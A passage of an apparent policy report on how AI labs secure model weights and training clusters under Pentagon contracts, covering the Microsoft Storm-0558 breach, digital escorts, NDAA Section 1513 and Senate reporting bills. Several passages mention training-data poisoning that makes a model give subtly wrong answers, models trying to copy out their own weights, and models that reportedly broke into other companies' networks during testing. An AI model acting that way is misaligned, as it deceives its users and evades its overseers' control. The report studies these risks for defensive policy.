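The separation also disadvantages government users. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could match four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as a connection to email and an interface through which other software could call the model. This is one anonymous person's estimate about an unclassified platform. Still, an approved copy that lags far behind the commercial product gives staff a reason to work around it.

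Running a model on a secure network doesn't undo earlier tampering. If an intruder in the training cluster trained a model to give subtly wrong answers on one subject, the lab would sign and deliver the altered weights. The signature shows only that nobody changed the files after signing. The department therefore has a reason to care about the training cluster's security besides the risk of theft.

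Better-protected government sites may also push attackers toward AI labs. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that as the Energy Department's laboratories become harder to penetrate, attackers have more reason to target their partners. They could take valuable data from a company without ever entering a government network. CSIS doesn't count how many attacks have shifted this way, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to the copies of model weights that an AI lab keeps for itself.

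### What the public contracts do not settle

Outsiders cannot rule out that these contracts also set security terms for the labs' own systems. OpenAI's February post does not mention the company's training cluster, checkpoints or research accounts. The department's May announcement gives no terms beyond lawful operational use.

The contract documents do not settle whether OpenAI must protect its model weights on its own systems. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, but the government had heavily redacted many of them, including the descriptions of new deliverables and all of OpenAI's "System Oversight" section. That section might contain such a requirement, but its title could just as easily refer to monitoring the deployed model.

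There is even dispute over which document is the final contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one released version called for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says this was an early draft whose wording it rejected. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

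Congress has also had trouble getting the terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the department had given lawmakers almost no details, and she requested the full contract language with all eight companies. In Warren (2026), *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, she asks about surveillance, autonomous weapons, testing and the choice of suppliers, but not about how well the companies protect their weights. The public argument over these deals has been about what the military may do with the models, so a security clause for the labs' own systems could be present or missing without attracting much notice.

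Under the July 2025 contracts, all four labs may receive sensitive material from the department, including benchmark datasets for military uses. The labs are also expected to refine models repeatedly for work such as intelligence analysis. If a dataset contains CUI, using it in the main research environment would bring those systems under the NIST standard. The labs have not disclosed whether they use such data there or keep it on a separate system.

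### Why a lab leaves its researchers out of it

A hypothetical lab with 2,000 researchers is considering stricter controls for all of them, including locked-down computers, approvals for access to weights, and a ban on copying checkpoints to personal machines. If the controls slow everyone by 5 percent, the lab loses 100 researcher-years every year (2,000 × 0.05). The lab could instead hire 100 people with security clearances to run an enclave and keep the researchers' existing controls unchanged.

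Both options take 100 person-years, but the lab doesn't see them as equal. Experienced AI researchers are harder to find than administrators and support engineers, and the government contract helps pay for the enclave. More importantly, the company-wide controls would not replace the enclave, which classified work requires. The cost formula for CUI contractors compares one option with the other, but the invented lab has to choose between the enclave alone and the enclave plus company-wide controls that take 100 researcher-years.

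OpenAI's 2025 agreement is worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. If a researcher costs the hypothetical lab $1 million a year in pay and computing, the slowdown also costs $100 million a year, which could cancel out all the income from a contract of that size. The later classified agreements may be worth more, but their value is not public.

The calculation changes once the lab counts its own losses from theft. If stolen weights would cost it $5 billion in lost business, controls that cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points would save $100 million a year on average and pay for themselves. But the lab can measure a slowdown within months, while nobody can confidently measure a two-point change in the risk of theft. The public would also bear some of the damage, for instance if a hostile state used the model for cyberattacks, and the lab has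 no financial reason to count that part.

The 5 percent figure is also doubtful, because the loss depends heavily on which controls the lab picks. Each percentage point equals 20 researcher-years at the hypothetical lab. Requiring a second person to approve bulk transfers of weights might affect a few dozen people on an ordinary day, while taking internet access away from every research computer would affect everyone. A lab that treats "defense-grade security" as a single package will overestimate how much research time the most useful measures take.

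Citizenship requirements strengthen the case for a small enclave. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, and, as Thiergart pointed out, many of the labs' technical staff are not citizens. If 30 percent of the hypothetical lab's researchers were foreign citizens, a company-wide clearance rule would exclude 600 people, while an enclave would restrict only who could fill its 100 jobs. This is a reason not to require clearances company-wide, but it is a weak argument against most other controls, since foreign researchers can also work on locked-down computers.

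An enclave also makes staffing easier. The lab can recruit people who already hold clearances, often from the military or other contractors, instead of waiting for the government to investigate the lab's existing employees. Employees who object to military work don't have to join the project or hold a clearance. The Washington Examiner reports that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging the company's chief executive not to agree to classified use. A separate team would not have satisfied them, because they opposed the deal itself.

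Anthropic's experience gives labs another reason to keep the investment small. The department had built Claude deeply into its systems and still moved most of its classified work elsewhere within months. Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake and wants several suppliers, because the leading model can change from month to month. A lab can close or shrink an enclave if the department leaves. It would be reckless to reorganize 2,000 researchers around the demands of a customer that intends to be able to switch. However, securing the weights would still be worthwhile after the customer left.

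### Ways an enclave could help the rest of the lab

Security practices would most likely spread from classified to commercial work through people who do both. A cleared researcher who spends two days a week on the classified system and three on commercial models would get used to practices such as recording who opened a file, and might ask why the training cluster lacks them. OpenAI's safety researchers could spread practices this way if they divide their time. Engineers at a military command overseas probably couldn't, because they would rarely deal with the people who run the cluster.

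Staff can also move the other way. An enclave needs good security engineers, and a lab in a hurry may take them from the team that protects its weights. If the invented lab filled ten of its 100 enclave jobs this way, its training cluster could be less secure until it replaced those engineers.

Labs might also benefit from threat briefings. The July 2025 contracts allow the department to brief all four labs on missions and threats to inform the development and release of their technology. A warning about how a foreign intelligence service breaks into cloud accounts would also help a lab protect systems outside the enclave. But the wording may refer to threats that the military faces rather than hackers who want the lab's weights, and The Intercept does not report whether the department briefed any lab on such hackers. A cleared employee also can't repeat classified details to uncleared colleagues.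 The lab's head of security would need a clearance, or the government would have to supply an unclassified version that the cluster's administrators could act on.

CSIS recommends that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, partly so that the companies receive threat intelligence and quick help after an incident. This implies that a partnership with a national laboratory does not by itself give a company enough of either.

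The software a lab uses to deliver weights to a classified network may be the easiest thing to reuse across the company. For each delivery, the lab has to know exactly which files it is sending, who approved the transfer and whether anyone changed the files on the way. The same software could record every copy of the weights inside the company and block unapproved transfers. The extra cost would be modest because the lab has already paid for the software, but researchers move checkpoints far more often than a delivery team does and would notice every delay.

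No public evidence so far shows that the classified work has made a training cluster more secure. Neither OpenAI nor the department has said that it improved security elsewhere in the company, and The Intercept's account of the contracts mentions no such improvement. Labs have good reasons to keep these details private, so they may have made improvements without announcing them. But the companies' disclosures are evidence against such improvements. By September 2026, The Intercept notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Both had already supplied models for classified use, but the department's approval of the classified networks did not cover the labs' own test systems.

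## Microsoft's government cloud and its corporate network

AI labs have only recently begun to put models on government networks, so there is little history to show how well separation works. Microsoft, which now also has an agreement to put AI on classified networks, has a longer record. For about a decade it has run cloud services for sensitive federal data alongside its commercial cloud and its own corporate network. During that time, hackers linked to China and Russia broke into the corporate network, and Chinese hackers read a cabinet secretary's email. Microsoft is therefore a good test of whether a separate government service can stay secure when the company's own network is breached.

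### A consumer key that opened government email

When a person signs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret cryptographic key. The email server admits anyone whose token has a valid signature, so a thief who has the key can forge a token in anyone's name without knowing a password.

In May and June 2023, hackers with ties to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to get into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals around the world. In the US government, they reached the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about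 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft ran one identity system for consumers and another for organizations, each with its own keys. When customers asked for a single place to look up the valid keys for both, Microsoft built one but did not adequately update the software that applications used to check tokens. As a result, some applications, including email, accepted keys from either system. The Board found that this flaw allowed the stolen key to give access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations.

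Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys rarely and by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process led to a major outage. Unlike the system for organizations, the consumer system did not replace keys automatically, and nothing alerted staff when a key was too old. The security of the State Department's email therefore depended on how Microsoft managed keys for a consumer service unrelated to government work.

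The Board does not list the Department of Defense among the victims or say whether any of the affected mailboxes were in Microsoft's separate government clouds. The theft is stronger evidence about the identity systems that Microsoft's customers relied on than about the defense cloud.

The victims also depended on Microsoft to find out what had happened. The State Department detected the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, called "Big Yellow Taxi." The Commerce Department had not bought those logs. Microsoft could turn on the logging after the attack, but it had not collected the earlier data that Commerce needed to investigate.

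### How the key may have left the secure network

Microsoft's investigators tested 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key. When the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, the company still did not know how or when the theft had happened. The Board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

In September 2023, Microsoft posted an apparent explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft wrote that a signing system had crashed in 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of what the program held in memory. It wrote that staff had moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, and that the hackers had compromised the account of an engineer who could open it. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of any dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November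 but did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment and that the hackers had reached it through an engineer's account. The company had no logs that could confirm this.

The compromise of the engineer's account is better established. Microsoft bought the networking company Affirmed Networks in 2020, and believes Storm-0558 had already hacked an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which brought the hacked device onto its network. The hackers captured a token, used it to pose as the engineer between April and August 2021, and looked for documents about identity systems. The Board found no direct evidence linking this intrusion to the stolen key.

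The crash dump hypothesis is unproven, but it describes a risk that AI labs also face. Training runs crash too, and a dump from a training cluster could contain part of a model's weights or a credential for reaching them. If engineers analyze such a dump on an ordinary company network, that data leaves the cluster without anyone breaking in.

### A verdict on the whole company

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate." It said Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. Automatic key replacement, or an alert for aging keys, would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. A system for detecting forged tokens could probably have stopped or exposed the attack.

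Other cloud providers had such protections. Google, which hackers linked to the same group had attacked in 2009, rebuilt its identity system to record tokens as it issued them where possible, so that it could detect tokens it had not issued. Each of Amazon's signing keys authorized only a specific action. These examples weaken the argument that no company could have stopped a state-backed attacker. The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for company-wide reform with specific deadlines, and consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved.

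In January 2024, before the Board had finished its review, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion. A group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had gained access to highly sensitive corporate email accounts. Nearly two months later, Microsoft added that the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems. The incident fell outside the Board's review, but the Board took it as a sign that Microsoft had still not fixed its security governance.

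The Board does not report that the Russian hackers entered a government cloud, but a company's email and source code can help an attacker break into one. Engineers discuss unfixed flaws by email, and a weakness that hackers find in the source code may exist in both the commercial and government services if they run the same software.

### Digital escorts

Microsoft's government cloud also depended on staff outside it. The Defense Department requires people who handle its most sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, but many of the engineers who understood Microsoft's products worked abroad. In July 2025, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed how the company had dealt with this problem for nearly a decade.

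An engineer in China, for example, would file an online ticket to take on a maintenance job. A US worker with a security clearance, called a digital escort, picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort entered them into the government's cloud. The engineer never controlled the system directly, so Microsoft could treat the arrangement as meeting the citizenship rule.

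The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are below classified but include material that directly supports military operations. About 50 escorts at one contractor, Insight Global, handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China.

Cost was a main reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, a former Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, told ProPublica that defense officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered this unworkable because the labor costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said that using escorts let Microsoft enter the market faster.

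Insight Global advertised an escort job in January 2025 with pay starting at $18 an hour. At that rate, 50 full-time escorts would together earn less than $2 million a year ($18 × 2,080 hours × 50), while Microsoft's federal cloud business was worth billions. Hiring 50 skilled engineers instead would have cost several times as much and would not have been enough. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that only the people who work on a cloud service know how to fix its underlying problems. To do without those people, Microsoft would have needed a second set of experts for each service.

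The low pay contributed to a skills gap. The Insight Global advertisement mainly required a clearance and listed technical skills only as a preference. One escort told ProPublica that they could not tell whether the commands they entered were malicious. Erickson agreed that if an engineer sent a harmful script with an innocent name, such as "fix_servers.sh," the escort would not know it was harmful. NIST's guidance for maintenance on government premises had called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared.

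Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that a US employee reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. It also cited automated code reviews and monitoring. Nair said the remaining risk was minimal. These safeguards might well stop an engineer from casually looking at files, and the logs would help investigators afterward, but they are less convincing against a skilled spy who hides a back door in a routine update. The escort thought someone would eventually catch such an update, but did not know if they would catch it before it did any damage. ProPublica did not find that any escorted engineer had carried out an attack.

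Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But in August 2025, ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had given the Defense Department, and the plan did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

### What Microsoft and the department changed

Soon after the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems. It confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for government customers. The company would not tell ProPublica whether escorts would continue or whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work.

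Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, and he launched a review. The rules that followed were narrower. In September 2025, the department banned cloud vendors from using staff based in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by their foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The record-keeping requirement implies that foreign engineers elsewhere could still do some of the work. That December, President Trump signed the annual defense policy bill, which bans anyone based in China or another adversarial country from working on the department's systems (Dudley and Burke, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, 2025).

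These rules remove the most obvious danger, but an escort who lacks the expertise to understand a script still can't check it, wherever its author is based. An AI lab could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model fails on a classified network, the lab's cleared engineers may have to ask the uncleared researchers who built it for a fix. The engineers can keep those researchers away from the government's data, but they also need enough expertise to check the code the researchers send.

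Official reviews do not reliably find such dependence. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit." They Approved It Anyway* describes the FedRAMP review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. Reviewers began asking in 2020 for detailed diagrams of how the company encrypted that data. By late 2024 they still were not confident they could assess the system's security, but FedRAMP authorized it, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and stands by its products. Defense contractors also use GCC High, so even a carefully built enclave there depends on security that the reviewers could not verify.

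### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, four months after it disclosed the email intrusion. It expanded the program in 2024 after the Board's report. By April 2025, the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months to the program, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) put the effort at the equivalent of 35,000 engineers.

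Under the program, employees also now have a security priority tied to their performance reviews, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. Reviews presumably influence pay and promotion, so an engineer has a personal reason to fix an old system instead of adding a feature. More than 99 percent of full-time employees have also completed a mandatory training course, but the change to reviews responds more directly to the Board's complaint about culture.

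Some of the technical work addressed the failures behind the 2023 theft. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set a goal of replacing signing keys quickly and automatically and protecting them in special hardware. By September 2024, the company had done this for its public cloud and its US government clouds, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. The government clouds evidently needed the same fix as the public one, even if they used different keys.

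Other controls applied only to some employees. By November 2024, Microsoft had moved 28,000 high-risk users to secure virtual machines and issued almost 100,000 locked-down devices, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*. A company-wide upgrade can therefore apply the strictest controls to the people whose access poses the most risk.

Microsoft has published figures on its progress, and the trade press reported several of them. In the table, the September 2024 figures come from Computer Weekly's *Microsoft shares progress on Secure Future Initiative*, the April 2025 figures come from Petri, and the latest come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026).

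| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in methods that resist phishing | 92 percent of employees (April 2025) | 99.97 percent of user and device pairs (July 2026) |
| Tokens for Microsoft's own apps that standard software checks | 73 percent (September 2024) | 90 percent (April 2025) |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 (September 2024) | 1.4 million (July 2026) |

The latest progress report also puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7 percent. The term roughly means preventing a credential from one part of the company from working in another. A similar problem let an attacker use a consumer key to open government email. An attacker might need only one such credential, and at 98.7 percent, a company with 100,000 credentials would still have 1,300 that work across a boundary.

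Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft set these goals and measured the progress itself, and the results do not show how many attacks the changes have stopped. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, offers some outside support in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), where he credits Microsoft with significant effort to remove old technology and improve basic security.

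Microsoft received federal authorization to handle highly sensitive government data in June 2016, and ProPublica reports that it began using escorts around then. Microsoft met the government's requirements but still neglected its consumer keys five years later. It started the company-wide program only after a damaging theft, and expanded it after a public investigation.

An AI lab could not copy an effort of this size. The hypothetical lab with 2,000 researchers would need more than 15 years to match it, even if all of them worked on nothing else. But Microsoft had to repair a consumer identity system that was more than 20 years old and remove 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate customer-style environments within its cloud). A younger company has much less to clean up and can save money by acting before its systems grow that old.

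### What a government enclave inherits

Microsoft's government services relied on the rest of the company for identity systems, code and expert staff. A company can reduce each kind of dependence only by duplicating more of its systems and staff.

| What the enclave inherits | How to reduce the dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity systems | Give the enclave its own accounts, signing keys and administrators | A second system to run and monitor |
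| Code | Review updates and build the software inside the enclave | Slower updates and more reviewers |
| Expert staff | Hire cleared engineers who can diagnose problems themselves | Higher pay and a small pool of candidates |

An enclave looks cheap partly because it uses its parent company's resources. In Microsoft's case, these include code and people as well as tools. The company must either pay for duplicates or secure what it shares with the enclave, as with shared security tools under CMMC.

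This evidence applies only partly to AI labs. Microsoft and the Board have not reported that the hackers stole any model weights, and neither Exchange Online nor the escorted cloud systems were air-gapped classified networks, which have no connection to outside networks. An air gap would have stopped the 2023 attack because the hackers could not have sent their forged tokens to the server. It helps less against bad code or unqualified staff, since someone still has to bring in updates and decide whether they are safe.

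Most of a lab's weights, however, are on systems outside any air gap. If the lab's checkpoint storage accepts tokens from the same identity system as the company's email, a thief with a signing key could request the checkpoints in a researcher's name. Weights are much larger than emails, so the lab would be more likely to notice the transfer. But giving the checkpoint storage its own signing keys would be safer, and the lab could do that without moving any researchers into an enclave.

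## Section 1513 and other rules that reach model development

CMMC requirements depend on where a company keeps government information, and approval of a classified network depends on the government's copy of a model, so both can be limited to an enclave. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law that President Trump signed in December 2025, instead names model weights and the methods and data that a company uses to make them. The Department of Defense still has to turn the section into contract terms, and how it writes them will determine whether they cover a lab's training cluster or only the copies of a model that the government uses.

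### What the text requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The secretary must then amend the department's acquisition rules, or take similar action, to make companies follow the framework. Until the department does so, labs have no new duties under the section.

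The framework applies to any AI system that the department acquires and to "all associated components" of its development and deployment. The definition lists source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. Companies must comply if they develop, deploy, store or host such AI under a contract or other agreement with the department.

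The framework must address theft, tampering, data poisoning, insider threats, monitoring and incident reporting. Its security requirements should be proportional to the harm that would result if someone stole or altered the system, and should give priority to the most capable systems. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Under federal law, these include systems that handle classified information and some unclassified ones, such as those that support intelligence work or the command of military forces. "Similar" protection could therefore mean anything from the security of a well-run unclassified military network to locked rooms and cleared staff.

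The department must, as far as feasible, draw on existing NIST publications and build the framework as an extension of schemes it already runs, including CMMC. It could also borrow from newer work such as the SL5 draft standard, which is specific to AI data centers.

### Why the rule could reach the training cluster

The definition includes several things that a government copy of a model does not contain. A classified server holds the weights and the software that runs them, but the training data and details of the training methods usually stay in the lab's research environment. Much of the definition would therefore have no effect if the framework covered only the government's copy.

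The strictest tier supports the same conclusion. A model on a classified network already runs inside a national security system, so requiring "similar" protection there would add little. The requirement would matter more on a contractor's own systems, which have no such protection. The department could still satisfy the wording by applying the tier to the government's unclassified copies of a model, or to the systems a lab uses to tune one for military use.

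According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the neighboring Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI used within the department, including protection against poisoned data and unauthorized access. Section 1513 presumably does more. It may only extend similar rules to contractors that host the government's copies of models, but Congress would not have needed to mention development methods to do that.

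The framework must also address attacks that happen during training. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who poisons training data so that a model later departs from its commanders' intentions. Apollo tests AI models for this kind of behavior and has an interest in seeing more such work, but guarding only the finished model would indeed leave the training data exposed.

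### Why it could stop at the government's copy

The opening clause describes the framework's purpose as reducing risks to the department from its use of AI. The next clause refers to the security of AI systems "of the Department of Defense," and the item on insider threats mentions the department's workforce but not the lab's. A lawyer for an AI lab could argue that Congress wanted to protect the military from bad software and did not intend to regulate how companies guard their commercial research.

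The words "under which" support that argument. A lab that trained a model for the general market with its own money did not develop it under a defense contract. If the lab only deploys the model under such a contract, its duties might start with the copy it delivers.

Congress also told the department to keep the requirements "narrowly tailored" to the particular AI a company handles and to calibrate them to the task, as far as practicable. A company that only stores weights should not face the same controls as one that trains models. The strictest requirements should, where feasible, suit all of the department's software, with extra components for highly capable AI. Controls written for ordinary military software would barely cover checkpoints or experiment tools.

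However, the tailoring clause lists development as one of the tasks to calibrate for. The clause could limit the number of controls at each location while still covering every location that holds the weights. For instance, the training cluster might need only a second approval for bulk transfers and a reliable record of changes to the training data, while the classified copy kept its full set of military controls.

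The section's definitions favor a broad rule, but its drafting instructions favor a narrow one, and it leaves so much to the secretary that the department could probably defend either. The department's recent priorities make a narrow rule more likely. The legal commentator Jakub Kraus notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) that the department's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater danger and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows AI down. But he also sees cybersecurity as one safety issue on which the department and Congress appear to agree.

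### Four places in one lab

Consider a hypothetical lab that trains a model for the general market, sells access to businesses, and puts a copy on a classified network.

| Place | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining cluster | Covered, because the model's weights, data and methods come together there | Not covered, because the lab trained the model outside the contract |
| Research checkpoint store | Covered where it holds the model or earlier versions of it | Covered only for versions that the lab tunes for the department |
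| Commercial service | Covered, because its servers hold the same weights | Covered only if the department's staff use it |
| Classified copy | Covered | Covered |

Even under the broad reading, the requirement doesn't cover a model during pretraining, because the department can't acquire a model before the lab has made it. If the lab trains a model from January to March, releases it at the end of April and sells it to the department at the end of May, the requirement takes effect five months after training began. By then the pretraining cluster is probably training the next model, which the department has not bought. A thief could steal that model's weights from the cluster before the requirement applied to them.

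The checkpoint store would be the hardest place to divide. If it held 500 checkpoints and 40 were versions of the acquired model, the lab would have to secure the whole store or move those 40 elsewhere, because all 500 share a login system and administrators. A separate store might cost less at first, but researchers who compare new checkpoints with old ones would need access to both stores, which would slow down every comparison.

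The choice of reading could affect thousands of servers in the commercial service. Under the narrow reading, a lab could avoid most of the work by moving the department's users to an authorized government cloud. That move would not reduce the work under the broad reading, because the servers for ordinary customers would still hold the acquired model's weights.

The way the department connects the framework to CMMC could matter as much as either definition. CMMC covers the systems that handle CUI. If the department substituted weights for CUI in the scoping rules, every machine that stored weights would come into scope, along with the login systems that protect those machines. A lab could still reduce the burden by narrowing the boundary, but only by letting fewer people and machines handle weights. If 600 of the lab's 2,000 researchers could copy weights and new controls slowed them by 5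 percent, the lab would lose 30 researcher-years a year (600 × 0.05). If it cut that group to 150, it would lose 7.5. Under today's CUI rules, narrowing the boundary does not make the weights any less exposed.

### What counts as acquired

The department uses much of its AI as a service. Staff send questions to a model on someone else's servers, and the department never possesses the weights. The section doesn't specify whether this counts as acquiring an AI system. Federal procurement rules treat buying a service as an acquisition, and the section's references to hosting and deployment would make little sense if services were exempt. A lab could still argue that the department has acquired a system's answers but not the system.

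Whether the requirements cover successor models is a harder question. If a contract names one version, its replacement looks like a different system, and the lab might have no security obligations for it until the department buys it. If the contract promises access to the lab's latest models, the department has arguably acquired each successor in advance. The second kind of contract would extend the requirements to the pretraining cluster, but the lab would have to secure a training run before anyone knew whether the resulting model was worth selling.

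The department's supply chains make it harder to tell who must comply. Anthropic's Claude reached classified users through Palantir's Maven. A lab that supplies a model only through another contractor may have no agreement with the department. It would then fall outside the definition unless the new rule extended the duty to subcontractors, as CMMC does. A company that rents a training cluster to a lab could fall outside it for the same reason. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have their own agreements with the department, but a smaller data-center operator might not.

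A well-calibrated rule would drop the controls against theft for open models and keep those against tampering. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody gains from keeping the government's copy secret, but the department would still want to know that no one had poisoned the training data or changed the files.

### Weighing the cost of delay

Before imposing requirements, the secretary must consider their costs and benefits for the department, national security and US technological leadership. In particular, the secretary must weigh the security benefits against the slowing of AI development and deployment. The section also calls for a transparent comparison of competing requirements, so the department can see how much protection each one adds and what it costs.

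Companies will probably cite this test against any rule that applies to their researchers. But the government has to count the public damage from a theft, which a lab can ignore. Suppose controls that cost the hypothetical lab $100 million a year reduce the yearly chance of a theft that would cost it $5 billion by one percentage point. The controls would save the lab an average of $50 million a year, half of what it spends on them. If the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to the country, the same controls would prevent an average of $150 million in losses a year and pass the government's test.

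The test could also come out the other way, because slower research might harm the country more than it harms the lab, for instance if a foreign competitor took the lead. The damage from a theft and the value of a lead are both hard to estimate, so the result will depend heavily on the department's assumptions. This is a reason to compare controls one at a time, since an approval step for bulk transfers of weights might pass the test under assumptions that would make a company-wide internet ban fail it.

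### The state of the rule in late 2026

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Its only firm date was June 16, 2026, when the department's progress update to Congress was due, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The update goes to the congressional defense committees, and the section doesn't require anyone to publish it. The department does not appear to have published a framework or a draft contract rule by late November, though it may have done work it hasn't made public.

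Crowell & Moring points out that CMMC also began with a provision in a defense act and took years to come into effect. Congress passed that act, for fiscal 2020, in December 2019, and CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025. At the same pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031. The framework is supposed to build on CMMC, whose outside assessments are on hold. Unless the department restores those assessments or creates a separate check for AI, it might have to rely on labs to assess their own training clusters.

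The department can write AI contract terms faster than this when it has a narrower task and a deadline. On December 11, 2025, a week before Section 1513 became law, the White House budget office told agencies to put the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into contracts for language models. The department issued contract language on this in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. To help the department judge a model's answers, companies may have to supply information about how they trained and evaluated it, and they have 15 business days to answer a written notice about outputs that may break the rules. The department has not yet asked as publicly who can copy a model's weights.

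The defense act for fiscal 2027 could still change the section or add a deadline, but Congress had not passed it by November 17. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the act's future as uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms.

### Bills that would make labs report a theft

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The bill would require a reporting clause in contracts with companies that supply frontier models to the department. Companies would have to send the department an initial report within 72 hours of discovering theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, poisoned training data, altered checkpoints or attempts by foreign adversaries to plant insiders. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities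 and certain worrying model behavior.

The clause would apply to incidents involving any model that the company develops, trains, hosts or provides, whether or not the department has bought it. A theft from a cluster training an unreleased commercial model would therefore apparently count. In each report, the company would have to identify the affected environment, including any training environment, and state whether anyone had taken or altered the weights. The bill would also cover a model that tried to copy out its own weights. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' networks during testing would probably count as unauthorized autonomous action, which has the seven-day limit.

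The reporting clause would not require a lab to make its cluster harder to break into. It could even favor careless labs, because the 72-hour deadline runs from when a lab discovers a breach, and a lab that keeps poor logs discovers fewer of them. Microsoft never established how hackers obtained its signing key, partly because it no longer had the logs. A reporting rule would work better if labs also had to record who opens and moves the weights.

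Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks introduced a second bill, S. 5601, on September 29. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department, if they or the developers of the models they use had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. The contracts could be for an AI system or for services that use one, so the bill does not share Section 1513's ambiguity about services.

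Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the second bill would require labs to tell the department about their security measures and who has access to model weights and training, in addition to reporting their failures. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. A false certification could expose a lab to the kind of False Claims Act case that contractors already face over CUI. That risk would give labs a financial reason to know who can access their checkpoints, although the reporting rules would still let them give many people access if they reported it truthfully.

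Neither bill had become law by mid-November. The 72-hour reports would also do little to help a lab whose weights had already been stolen, since nobody can recall a copied file. But they could help the department stop using an altered model and warn other labs about the attacker's methods.

### Guidance and ownership rules

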